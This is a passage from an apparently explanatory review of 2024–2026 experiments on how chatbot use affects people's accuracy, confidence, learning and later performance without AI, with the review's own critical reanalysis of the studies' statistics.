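| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, control group | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Payment and feedback improved accuracy in every column, including when people worked alone. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the control group and about 19 in the paid group, compared with working alone. The difference between those drops could be due to chance, because each person solved only one puzzle alone. But there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice. They made people better at the puzzles, so people also had more accuracy to lose when the chatbot was wrong.

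Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, participants with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for those who worked alone (g = 0.54). Part of this increase was justified. The chatbot was right about half the time, so people who had it answered about 51% of the puzzles correctly, roughly 5 points more than people without it. But their confidence was almost 12 points higher, and it was not significantly lower among those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot. In the third experiment, where participants rated their confidence in each answer, they were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

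### Whether following the AI is unreasonable

People follow doctors, maps and calculators without checking them, and they are usually right to do so. Shaw and Nave accept that such surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when the source is more accurate than the person's own reasoning. A participant who had found ChatGPT reliable with simple arithmetic had no reason to suspect that someone had instructed it to fail.

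The results from the first experiment allow a rough test of this defence. If a chatbot is right with probability p, and people respond to right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment, their expected accuracy is

p × 71.0% + (1 − p) × 31.5%.

For a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, this gives 67.5% + 1.6%, or about 69%. For one that is right 60% of the time, it gives 42.6% + 12.6%, or about 55%. Both are higher than the 45.8% people achieved alone. A chatbot would break even if it were right 36% of the time, so even the sabotaged one in the experiment helped participants on average.

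Participants would have done even better if they had copied every answer from the chatbot. Their accuracy would then have been 95% with one chatbot and 60% with the other. They did worse partly because they often left the chat closed and made their own mistakes.

An expert needs a much more reliable AI than a beginner does before it makes sense to stop checking its answers. For the participants who received payment and feedback, the same calculation gives a score of about 79% with a chatbot that is right 95% of the time and 67% with one that is right 60% of the time, compared with 64% alone. They would break even with a chatbot that is right about 53% of the time. Someone who could solve 90% of the puzzles unaided would do much worse by copying from the 60% chatbot.

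The calculation assumes that people would treat a chatbot that is 95% accurate the same way as one that is 60% accurate. They might not, since participants who received feedback rejected far more wrong answers. It also counts all errors equally, although a wrong dose of medicine matters more than a wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem.

Average accuracy therefore gives little reason to call the participants foolish for using the chatbot. It is fairer to criticize them for hardly distinguishing its good answers from its bad ones, since checking was often easy. In the bat-and-ball problem, a single addition exposes the mistake. Checking a chatbot's summary of a long contract takes far more work, and we can't tell from the puzzles how often people would do it.

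### Starting with the chatbot or starting alone

Zhi and colleagues studied a longer task with no single right answer, the essay about the polluted town of Bryn Bower. They randomly assigned 393 online participants to eight conditions, which combined a time limit of 10 or 30 minutes with access to a GPT-4o chatbot during the first third of that time, throughout, during the final third or not at all. In a pilot without a time limit, people took about 20 minutes on average. The chatbot had all seven documents but no internet access, and the researchers did not find it misrepresenting any document in their testing, so any harm was unlikely to come from false information.

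The table gives the average scores. Essays get points mostly for valid arguments and references to the documents, and recall is scored out of seven, with one point per document.

| Chatbot access | Essay, 10 minutes | Essay, 30 minutes | Recall, 10 minutes | Recall, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
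| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when given 10 minutes but the worst when given 30. The extra 20 minutes added about 3 points for people who never had the chatbot and almost 4 for those who got it at the end, but just 0.7 for those who had it only at the beginning and 1.2 for those who had it throughout.

The effect of access timing clearly differed between the two time limits (p < 0.001), but the evidence for this reversal is stronger than the evidence for the effect under either limit. Among the 10-minute groups, those with early or continuous access scored significantly higher than those with late access, but not significantly higher than those with no chatbot. Among the 30-minute groups, no two groups' essay scores differed significantly. On average, the two 30-minute groups that started alone scored about 1.2 points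 higher than the two that started with the chatbot, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.0. Zhi and colleagues do not report this comparison, and choosing a comparison after seeing the results makes finding a difference more likely. The data therefore suggest, but don't establish, that starting with the chatbot hurts when there is plenty of time.

The 30-minute recall scores support the same interpretation. People who had the chatbot throughout remembered significantly less about the documents than people who never had it. They were also worse at judging which documents were trustworthy, with 34.0% of their ratings correct compared with 44.3% for people who never had the chatbot. Participants gave these answers after the task, so the chatbot could not supply them.

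Zhi and colleagues suggest that an early answer anchors people, who then search less on their own. In the 30-minute condition, people with continuous access to the chatbot opened an average of 2.42 documents while writing, compared with 3.63 for people without it. Most people who had the chatbot from the start used it to summarize documents or clarify details, not to write the essay, but they still wrote fewer arguments than people who started without it.

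The researchers also counted the "unique" arguments in each essay, meaning those the chatbot had not given the participant. Having 30 minutes instead of 10 hardly raised this number for people who had the chatbot from the start, but raised it by 1.8 for the late group and 2.1 for the group without the chatbot. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because people with continuous access saw more valid arguments from the chatbot, so their own ideas were more likely to match one it had given them. For people without the chatbot, every argument counted as unique by definition.

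When people had 30 minutes, the one clear advantage of late access was that essays were less one-sided. The late group wrote about as many arguments as the group without the chatbot, but the average difference between arguments for and against was 3.42 instead of 4.41. Eight people in the late group had written only arguments against the company's offer before the chatbot became available. They then added an average of about two arguments in favour that also appeared in its replies. One of them had already decided and written the essay before asking the chatbot whether the city should accept. This participant's only arguments in favour, such as immediate financial relief, came from the benefits the chatbot listed.

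Getting access to the chatbot late in the task was little help to people who were short of time. Those given 10 minutes in total had the chatbot for just over three, and 38% said they made little or no use of it. Advice to think first and ask the AI afterwards may therefore work better for tasks with more time.

Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking varied slightly with the time limit and hardly at all with access to the chatbot. A researcher who had only surveyed these 393 people could therefore have concluded that the chatbot made no difference.

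### Advice written after a chatbot or a web search

Most people who don't ask a chatbot look things up another way, so web search is often a more realistic comparison than no help. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. In the one that Zhi and colleagues describe, people used either a chatbot or a search engine to learn about gardening, then wrote advice on it. The chatbot users spent less time on the task, reported learning less deeply and wrote sparser advice.

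According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), Melumad and Yun also had 1,501 people rate the advice without knowing how the writers had researched it. These evaluators found the advice based on chatbot searches less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

People using a search engine have to open pages, compare them and decide what matters, whereas chatbot users get a finished summary. Doing that work may be why people retain what they learn. Chatbot users also spent less time on the task, which could explain part of the result, since those who stopped early had less opportunity to learn. But time is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because Zhi and colleagues gave everyone in a condition the same number of minutes and still found poorer recall among people with continuous access.

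Zhi and colleagues object that the gardening task had low stakes and did not require people to weigh conflicting sources, and that some participants may already have known about gardening. Random assignment should spread such knowledge evenly between the groups, but differences in knowledge within each group could still make the scores noisier. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* adds that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. Someone planning their own garden might read the chatbot's answer more carefully or ask it more questions.

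### ChatGPT and training in causal reasoning

Schools can also teach students to reason and then let them use AI. Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, tested this with 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan. The students wrote recommendations of up to 180 words on how to make graduates more aware of the university's merchandise and more likely to buy it. Some could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o, some first received training in causal reasoning, some had both and some had neither.

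The training was a short game with 12 questions about policies in an imaginary city. Students practised setting out a chain of causes and effects, explaining why each link holds, and stating when a claim would be false. The other students answered questions about the same city without lessons or feedback. Twenty master's students then graded the recommendations from 1 to 5, with three graders for each text, and did not know which group each writer was in.

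Students who had neither ChatGPT nor training earned an estimated grade of 2.09, and access to ChatGPT raised the grade by 0.86 points. It also brought students' recommendations closer to those of three experts. Training did not raise the grade, but it changed what students wrote. The researchers used an LLM to score the texts and found that training alone increased explanations of why an idea would work by about 0.55 standard deviations, and statements of when it might fail by about 0.85. ChatGPT alone increased neither, although it made students' reasoning more coherent. Training also made their ideas more varied, which ChatGPT alone did not do.

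### What the grading rubric missed

The graders scored only how well a recommendation would make graduates notice the merchandise and how well it would get them to buy it. A top score for awareness required a campaign across many channels, such as alumni groups on LinkedIn and reunion events, with features like special collections for each decade. A top score for usage required measures such as international shipping and bulk orders. A student who warned that expensive products wouldn't suit recent graduates on low salaries earned no points for the warning and had fewer of the 180 words left for listing channels.

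Among texts that were otherwise similar on the measured features, grades were lower for those with more explanations of why an idea would work, more statements of when it might fail, or a main idea further from everyone else's. The training therefore taught students to write things that did not earn higher grades under the rubric. Renda's Bocconi University article, *Better evaluations with ChatGPT. Critical thinking broadens ideas*, describes the task as particularly well suited to an LLM because it is a standard kind of marketing assessment. The trial's registration, *Causal Reasoning and AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Asirvatham, 2025), also lists ratings of novelty and feasibility, but the paper's main analysis of performance uses only the two marketing criteria and similarity to the experts.

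Asirvatham and colleagues argue that ChatGPT improved the substance of the work as well as the writing. When they adjusted for coherence, the number and variety of ideas, and writing style, the benefit fell from 0.86 points to 0.36. They interpret the remaining 0.36 as an improvement in content. But ChatGPT itself changed several of these features, so the adjustment can't cleanly separate style from substance, a weakness it shares with the mediation analyses in surveys. Some of the remainder could also come from ChatGPT being good at naming exactly the kinds of channels and offers that the rubric lists.

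The sample is also less informative than its size suggests. The researchers randomly assigned 13 whole classes rather than individual students, so three of the four conditions had only three classes each. Students in the same class share a teacher and a timetable, which may make their scores similar. If just 2% of the variation in grades lay between classes, the 1,053 students would provide about as much information as 405 assigned individually. In the registration, the researchers treated students as independent when they calculated how small an effect the trial could detect. An effect as large as 0.86 points is unlikely to be due to chance in how classes were assigned, but the smaller differences are less certain.

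### OpenAI's part in the Bocconi experiment

OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, helped run the experiment. Two of the paper's authors work there, a third did during the research, and a fourth was a paid contractor. These ties are a reason to read the interpretation carefully, although the researchers registered the trial in advance and the graders did not know which students had used ChatGPT. The paper also reports results unflattering to the product, such as the finding that ChatGPT alone did not make students better at explaining why ideas would work.

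OpenAI goes further than the paper in its own summary, *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), where it writes that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT", because they still had to choose what to ask, evaluate the replies and decide what to submit. Students could do these things, but the grades and text scores don't show how many did. A student could also have pasted in the case and submitted the first reply.

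Asirvatham and colleagues also conclude that students keep using a skill they have learned when ChatGPT is available. Students who had both the training and ChatGPT wrote more explanations and conditions than those who had only ChatGPT. But they had finished the training only minutes earlier and saw a reminder just before the task to use the skills from the game. Some may have told ChatGPT to include what the game had taught them, which would take some understanding but much less practice than reasoning through the case themselves. The experiment can't show whether they would remember the skill a month later without a reminder.

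The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the students learned anything from ChatGPT or only submitted what it produced. To find out, they would have had to give the students another case to solve without it.

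## Short experiments that take the AI away

In 2026 several teams published experiments in which adults worked with an AI for no more than about half an hour, then immediately took a test without it.

### Fraction problems with and without a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 increasingly hard fraction problems. Some had a chatbot that could already see each problem, so they could get the answer just by asking. Everyone then did three problems without help, one of which was (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they solved.

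People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. The chatbot users also skipped more problems. These percentages come from the paper's sixth version, of October 2026; an earlier version gave 73% for those who had worked alone. The test had only three problems, so the 17-point gap is about half a problem per person.

Liu and colleagues interpret the skipping as a loss of persistence. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't learn what they are capable of. They leave both possible explanations for future work to test. Engadget's *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains* told readers that ten minutes of AI use made people dependent on the technology and led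 to burnout, but skipping a few fraction problems is not evidence of either.

### Unequal exclusions

Liu and colleagues calculated the 17-point gap after excluding 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%). Removing different kinds of people from each group can undo the similarity that random assignment creates.

This experiment had no test before the chatbot became available, so the only early evidence of anyone's skill came from problems that the AI group could solve with its help. Someone in the control group who couldn't add 3/5 and 1/4 would get that problem wrong, but an equally weak participant in the AI group could get the answer from the chatbot. Screening people on such problems removes weak performers mainly from the control group, which raises its average on the final test even if the chatbot has no effect.

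The size of the distortion depends on how the excluded people would have done on the test. Suppose they would have solved 20% of the problems. The averages for everyone originally assigned to each group would then be:

Control group: (120 × 74% + 43 × 20%) / 163 = 59.8%

AI group: (185 × 57% + 6 × 20%) / 191 = 55.8%

The gap shrinks from 17 points to 4. If the excluded people would have solved 40% of the problems, it would be about 9 points, and if they would have solved none, it would disappear. It would stay at 17 only if they would have done as well as the people who remained. So we can't determine from the first experiment alone how large the effect is, or even whether there is one.

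### A pretest without the chatbot

Liu and colleagues fixed this problem in their second experiment, with 667 people. Everyone first solved three simple fraction problems without AI, before learning which group they were in. The chatbot could not have influenced these answers, so screening participants on them doesn't favour either group. The control group also had a panel explaining how to add, multiply and divide fractions, which disappeared before the test, so both groups lost some form of help.

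This time the AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group 77%, and the difference in skipping was not statistically significant. The 6-point gap is less than a fifth of a problem per person. It is close to the 4 points calculated above, but the gap could also have been smaller than in the first experiment because of the new panel or chance.

The researchers repeated the comparison using only people who had solved all three pretest problems. The control group solved 85% of the test problems and the AI group 78% (p = 0.03), while skip rates were 5% and 7%. The size of the control group is slightly unclear, because removing 173 of 318 people should leave 145, but Liu and colleagues give 140. With a p-value this close to the usual cutoff of 0.05, a discrepancy of a few people could affect whether the difference is statistically significant.

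The choice of test problems may also have helped the control group in both experiments. The first test problem was identical to a practice problem, and the second contained the same sum, 2/3 + 1/4. Someone who had worked out 11/12 by hand a few minutes earlier had an advantage over someone who had copied the chatbot's final answer. Some of the gap may therefore reflect memory for particular sums rather than general skill with fractions.

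### The same test with reading

The third experiment used reading comprehension, which is closer to critical thinking as this field defines it. For each question, participants read two short texts and had to say how the writer of one would respond to the other. In one pair, an analyst uses a model to predict that a new bus lane will slow most commuters in its first year, while two economists argue that the benefits of such lanes take several years to appear. The correct answer is that the economists would encourage the analyst to check whether the delays last.

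Liu and colleagues had participants answer five questions with or without GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and then three more without it. They excluded 33 of the 201 participants for failing an attention check or a single pretest question, 19 of the 104 in the AI group and 14 of the 97 in the control group. On the final three questions, the AI group answered 76% correctly, compared with 89% for the control group. The standardized difference was 0.42, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.73.

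The AI group also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% in the control group. If skipped questions were counted as wrong, the AI group correctly answered about 83% of the questions they attempted (76 divided by 92), and the control group about 90% (89 divided by 99). Skipping would then account for roughly half of the 13-point gap, and wrong answers for the rest. In the second fraction experiment, however, people who had used AI solved fewer problems but did not clearly skip more.

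### Programmers learning a new library

Liu and colleagues tested fractions, a skill most adults learned at school. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something new. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. One task was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program keep running.

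The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and were told to work as fast as they could. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an assistant running GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. All the programmers then took a 27-point quiz without AI, which covered the concepts behind the library, reading code and finding errors.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average (d = 0.738, p = 0.01). With 26 people in each group, the 95% interval for d runs from about 0.2 to 1.3, so the true effect could be small or very large. A difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is 15.4 percentage points, but Shen and Tamkin report it as 17%. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works and Shen did the research as a fellow, gives average scores of 50% and 67% in its summary.

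AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The average may slightly understate the time they saved, because four people in the control group ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished. But some AI users spent as long as 11 minutes writing to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin think that the control group learned more because it had to fix its own mistakes. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median AI user. Some errors came from misunderstanding Trio, for example by starting an operation without waiting for its result. To fix them, programmers had to understand ideas that were also on the quiz. The gap between the groups was largest on questions about finding errors, which fits this explanation, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

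They also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns.

| How programmers used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
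| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 33% on the quiz, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 69%. Time spent on the task doesn't explain the difference, because the people who kept asking the assistant to fix their code took the longest and scored lowest.

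### Why asking for answers may not explain the low scores

Liu and colleagues found a similar division in their second experiment. People who mainly asked the chatbot for answers did worse on the test than those who asked for hints, those who didn't use it and the control group. In both studies, AI seems to do harm when people use it to avoid thinking, but not when they use it to understand the problem.

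These comparisons are not causal, because participants chose how to use the AI. Suppose 50 strong students would solve 80% of a test and 50 weak ones would solve 50%, regardless of how they used a chatbot. If 10 of the strong students and 30 of the weak ones ask it for answers, those 40 will average 57.5%, and the other 60 will average 70%. Asking for answers will appear to lower scores by 12.5 percentage points, even though it has no effect.

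People do seem to sort themselves in this way. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports another fraction experiment, in which people who were less confident of solving the problems without AI asked it for more complete answers and scored lower on the later test. So did people who got less enjoyment from demanding thinking. Asking for more answers still went with lower scores after the researchers adjusted for confidence, but a single rating of confidence can't capture all the differences in skill and motivation.

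Liu and colleagues had a better measure of earlier skill, the pretest. People who asked for answers scored lowest on the final test and did worse on it than on the pretest, which makes it less likely that they were simply weaker at fractions to begin with. But the pretest problems took one step each, while two of the three test problems took several, so some people could do well on the first set and struggle with the second. Motivation could also explain these results, since someone who wants to finish quickly may solve three easy problems, have the chatbot do the next 11, and then put little effort into the last three. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the differences are not necessarily causal, and Anthropic says the same about the six patterns among programmers.

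The same problem affects the more encouraging finding. Shen and Tamkin conclude that some ways of using AI preserve learning, because the programmers who used it to understand the code scored about as well as the control group. But the control group included all kinds of programmers. If the people who asked only about concepts were better programmers than average, they might have scored 80% without AI, which would mean the AI held them back too.

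Random assignment does justify comparing the average results of people with and without AI. It also allows a rough estimate for those who asked for answers, if we assume that the chatbot had no effect on anyone else. According to Maier and colleagues, 61% of the participants in Liu's study said they used the chatbot mainly to get answers. The overall average loss of 6 points in the second experiment would then mean an average loss of about 10 points in this group (6 divided by 0.61). If the chatbot also harmed people who asked for hints, the loss for those who asked for answers would be smaller.

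### Changing how people use the AI

A better approach is to randomly influence how people use the AI. Maier and colleagues did this with 704 adults in the United Kingdom, who practised ten fraction problems and then solved six new ones alone. The AI assistant explained how to approach a problem but gave the complete answer only to people who explicitly asked for it.

Practising with this assistant did not significantly lower test scores. People who had practised with it solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 65% for people who had practised alone. The 95% interval, calculated from the group sizes and the spread of scores, runs from about 11 points worse to 5 points better, so the result is compatible with both no effect and the 6-point loss that Liu and colleagues found. The assistant helped during practice, when people who had it solved 77% of the problems and people without it solved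 68%.

Maier and colleagues suggest that their assistant did less harm because people had to deliberately choose to get a full answer. Fewer than 40% of its users ever did, and on average they did so on only 18% of the nine problems the researchers analysed. However, the comparison with Liu's chatbot isn't controlled, because the studies also differed in their participants, test problems and other details.

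A randomly chosen half of the people with the assistant received feedback after each problem. The feedback described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their own practice, and prompted them to notice whether they understood the method. People who received feedback asked for complete answers on about 11.5% of problems, compared with 16.5% for those who didn't, and solved about 65.5% of the test problems, compared with 60%.

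The evidence for this benefit is modest. Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, and found p = 0.03 for test scores. An ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The feedback may also have worked partly by making people pay more attention. On average, it prevented less than half an answer request per person over nine problems, but raised scores by about a third of a problem out of six. So small a drop in requests probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

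Offering points for using less help did not work as well. Some participants earned 10 points for a correct answer if they asked for no more than guidance, but only 1 point if they asked for the complete answer. They used the assistant less, but did not ask for significantly fewer complete answers or do better on the test.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, also deducted points for using help. In their study, 124 American adults with university degrees used clues to put six objects in order. For 20 minutes in the middle of the experiment, some could press a button labelled as AI help, which revealed the correct position of one object. Participants earned one point for a correct solution and lost either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point for each press. The AI help was simulated and gave no explanations, so the results may not carry over to chatbots.

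After the researchers removed the button, all three groups were equally accurate at placing objects. But people who had been offered the cheaper help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who never had help and 87 for those offered the more expensive help. All three groups had become faster and more accurate overall since the start, so the cheaper help seems to have slowed improvement without reversing it. It is less clear that using the button caused this. People offered the cheaper help pressed it about twice as often as those offered the more expensive help, but that difference could be due to chance, and 33 of the 82 people who had the button never pressed it.

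Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent a larger share of their time working before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made no clear difference once they accounted for that share. This result fits the idea that people should try a problem before consulting AI. But people chose how long to try first, and those who were making progress had good reason to keep going.

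### What a test minutes later measures

A lower score after AI use could mean that people lost ability, practised less or were annoyed at losing a useful tool. Lost ability would be the most worrying. Missed practice could be made up later, and annoyance might pass within minutes.

None of the programmers had used Trio before, so lost ability doesn't explain their result. The AI group learned less about it. Lost ability probably doesn't explain the fraction results either, since people who learned fractions years ago would hardly forget them after a dozen problems with a chatbot. The control group had just solved those problems by hand and may have been better prepared for the test. To separate missed practice from harm, researchers could add a third group that watches an unrelated video during the practice period. If people who used AI did as well as that group, they would only have missed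 the benefit of practice. If they did worse, something about using the AI would have hurt their performance.

Frustration remains a possible explanation, particularly in the reading experiment, where people who had used AI skipped more questions. Liu and colleagues tried to account for it by giving the control group a panel of tips and then removing that too. But the panel contained general advice, such as reading the question first, and losing it is much less annoying than losing a chatbot that answers every question. Pay didn't depend on performance, so participants also had little financial reason to keep trying. A longer test would help distinguish frustration from missing knowledge, because only frustration should fade as people get used to working alone.

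The programmers' comments suggest another possibility, that people with AI put less effort into learning. One wrote, "I feel like I got lazy," and said they had not read the introduction to Trio as closely as they otherwise would have. Another said they spent less time than usual on understanding the library because of the time limit. Participants in both groups received $150 whatever their score. At work, programmers who expect to use a library for years have more reason to study it, although they also face deadlines.

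Some participants may have used AI during the tests that were meant to exclude it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did in a second pilot with stricter warnings, so the researchers switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use other AI tools and required answers as fractions to discourage calculator use. If some participants used a chatbot during the final test anyway, the scores partly measured assisted performance, and the direction of the error would depend on which group cheated more.

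None of these experiments tested people again days or weeks later. Delayed tests are more common in studies of students, and the gap doesn't always disappear. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that chess learners who could ask an AI for help whenever they wanted were still behind weeks after their training ended. A delayed test would rule out annoyance at having just lost the chatbot as the cause of the gap, but it wouldn't show whether experienced professionals lose skills they already have. Researchers have to study that over months of ordinary work.

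## Student learning tested later without AI

Students often practise with AI for weeks and then sit exams without it, so researchers can compare students' AI-assisted work with what they have learned. Chatbot users did worse than other students on later tests without AI in experiments in Turkey and Brazil, but better in one at a US college.

### Two chatbots in Turkish maths lessons

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4 at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Their paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, appeared in PNAS in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed an earlier topic, students practised problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice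 problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, which differed only in what students could use during practice. Control classes had their notes and textbook. A second group also had a chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT and would usually give the solution if asked. A third group had a version of the chatbot that was given the correct solution to each problem, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the full solution.

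| Average score | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Chatbot with teacher-designed hints | 65% | 32% |

In practice, students scored 48% higher than the controls with the plain chatbot and 127% higher with the hint version. On the exam, those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than the controls, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95% interval roughly 1 to 10), or about 0.19 standard deviations. The hint version did no detectable harm, but its users learned no more than the controls despite their higher practice scores.

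Students who used the plain chatbot did not notice that they had learned less than they would have without it, and those who used the version with hints believed they had done better on the exam.

Bastani and colleagues think students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch" and copied its answers. The messages support this, since students most often just asked for the answer. The chatbot's mistakes could also have lowered exam scores. When the researchers gave it each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. They argue that mistakes weren't the main problem, because students did not do significantly worse on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot had got wrong through faulty reasoning. But this estimate is imprecise. For problems that the chatbot always got right, the estimated exam loss was only 3.5 points and could have been zero. The hint version both withheld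 solutions and had correct ones to work from, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed.

### A surprise test after 45 days

The Turkish students sat each exam within the same session, so their results don't show how long the loss lasted. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), Barcaui tested students after 45 days. He randomly assigned 120 Brazilian business undergraduates to study artificial intelligence with or without ChatGPT, and they had two weeks to research a topic and prepare a ten-minute presentation. For the test, he invited them to a session without saying what it was for and gave them 20 multiple-choice questions.

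Among the 85 students who took the test, those who had used ChatGPT answered 57.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.5% for the comparison group (d = 0.68, 95% interval 0.24 to 1.12). Similar numbers from each group missed the test, but the absentees in one group may still have differed from those in the other. Barcaui didn't check whether the comparison group had avoided AI. If some of its members used a chatbot, the true difference could be larger.

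ChatGPT users reported studying for 3.2 hours on average, compared with 5.8 hours for the others, so they may have remembered less simply because they studied less. Barcaui writes that a gap of 6.5 percentage points remained after he adjusted for study time, with an interval from 1.9 to 11.1. But the averages, spreads and group sizes he reports imply a much wider interval, from about −4 to 17 points, because the two groups' study times overlapped so little that it is hard to separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of time. The same figures imply a test statistic of about 10.8 for the difference in study time, more than twice the 4.9 he gives. The main result fits his figures, but the claim that ChatGPT did harm beyond reducing study time has little support.

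Barcaui also concludes that ChatGPT users forgot faster, but he didn't test anyone straight after the presentations, and his graph of forgetting assumes that both groups started at 100%. The ChatGPT group may instead have learned less to begin with and then forgotten at the same rate. He also assigned each student one topic but drew the questions evenly from all of them, so it is unclear how many questions covered what a student had prepared.

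### Better scores at a US college

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in spring 2025. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR and write an essay of about 500 words. All of them received an introductory text and could search the web. A randomly chosen half could also use AI and had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, and about two thirds of this group used it. Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions without help. A week later, 204 students returned to answer ten new questions and write another essay, both without AI.

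On the first test, which had five questions, students without AI answered 56.3% correctly, and access to AI raised this by 6.7 percentage points, or 0.27 standard deviations. On a ten-question test a week later, the gain was 5.1 points, about three quarters of the original, but it was still 0.27 standard deviations because scores were less spread out. Contractor and Reyes used standard deviations in a March 2026 draft and estimated that about 110% of the gain persisted. Both gains are small in practical terms, at about a third of a question on the first test and half a question on the second.

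Cheating may explain part of the first gain. Students in the AI group were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on that test, according to proctors or their own later admission. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for at most 2.2 of the 6.7 points.

The essays students wrote without AI a week later also improved, but less clearly. Human graders and an AI model scored them from 0 to 10 without being told which group the writers had been in. Access to AI in the first session raised scores for writing style and for relevance to the question by about 0.4 points each. Scores for accuracy, evidence and organization rose too, as did overall quality, but these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14 for overall quality). The gains in style and relevance would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing five qualities at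 once.

Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, but students with AI reported spending less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. They also enjoyed the task more.

### Augmentation and automation users

Contractor and Reyes used an AI model to sort students' ChatGPT conversations. The model classed 49% of users as augmentation users, who asked for explanations or comments, and 32% as automation users, who had ChatGPT write for them. Another 8% did both, and the rest used ChatGPT only for unrelated things. The table shows how many standard deviations each type of user scored above the students without AI.

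| Type of user | First test | Test a week later | Essay written with AI | Essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Automation | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

Automation users handed in much better essays in the first session, but wrote no better than the control group once they had to work alone. Contractor and Reyes conclude that gains persist for augmentation users but not for automation users. The essay results support this better than the test results, in which both types of user lost about 0.15 standard deviations over the week. The later differences between the two types could also easily be due to chance. As in the short experiments, students chose how to use ChatGPT, and those who used it both ways are counted in both rows.

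Even the automation users scored no lower than the control group on either test. Having ChatGPT write an essay doesn't seem to have stopped them from learning the facts, perhaps because they still read the introductory text or ChatGPT's version of it.

### Other trials in 2026

In several other trials, AI improved the work students did with it but did not change what they learned. In a trial summarized by Contractor and Reyes, Bassner and colleagues (2026) gave programming students in Munich a 90-minute Java exercise with ChatGPT, a tutoring chatbot or no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the control group, but neither gained more on a supervised test without AI. The analysis covers only 275 of the 452 students assigned.

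*Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) describes a similar result in a course on mathematical proof, where one group of students got access to an AI tutor earlier than the other. That group scored higher on the next two homework assignments, and the difference disappeared once everyone had the tutor. The homework benefit did not carry over to exams.

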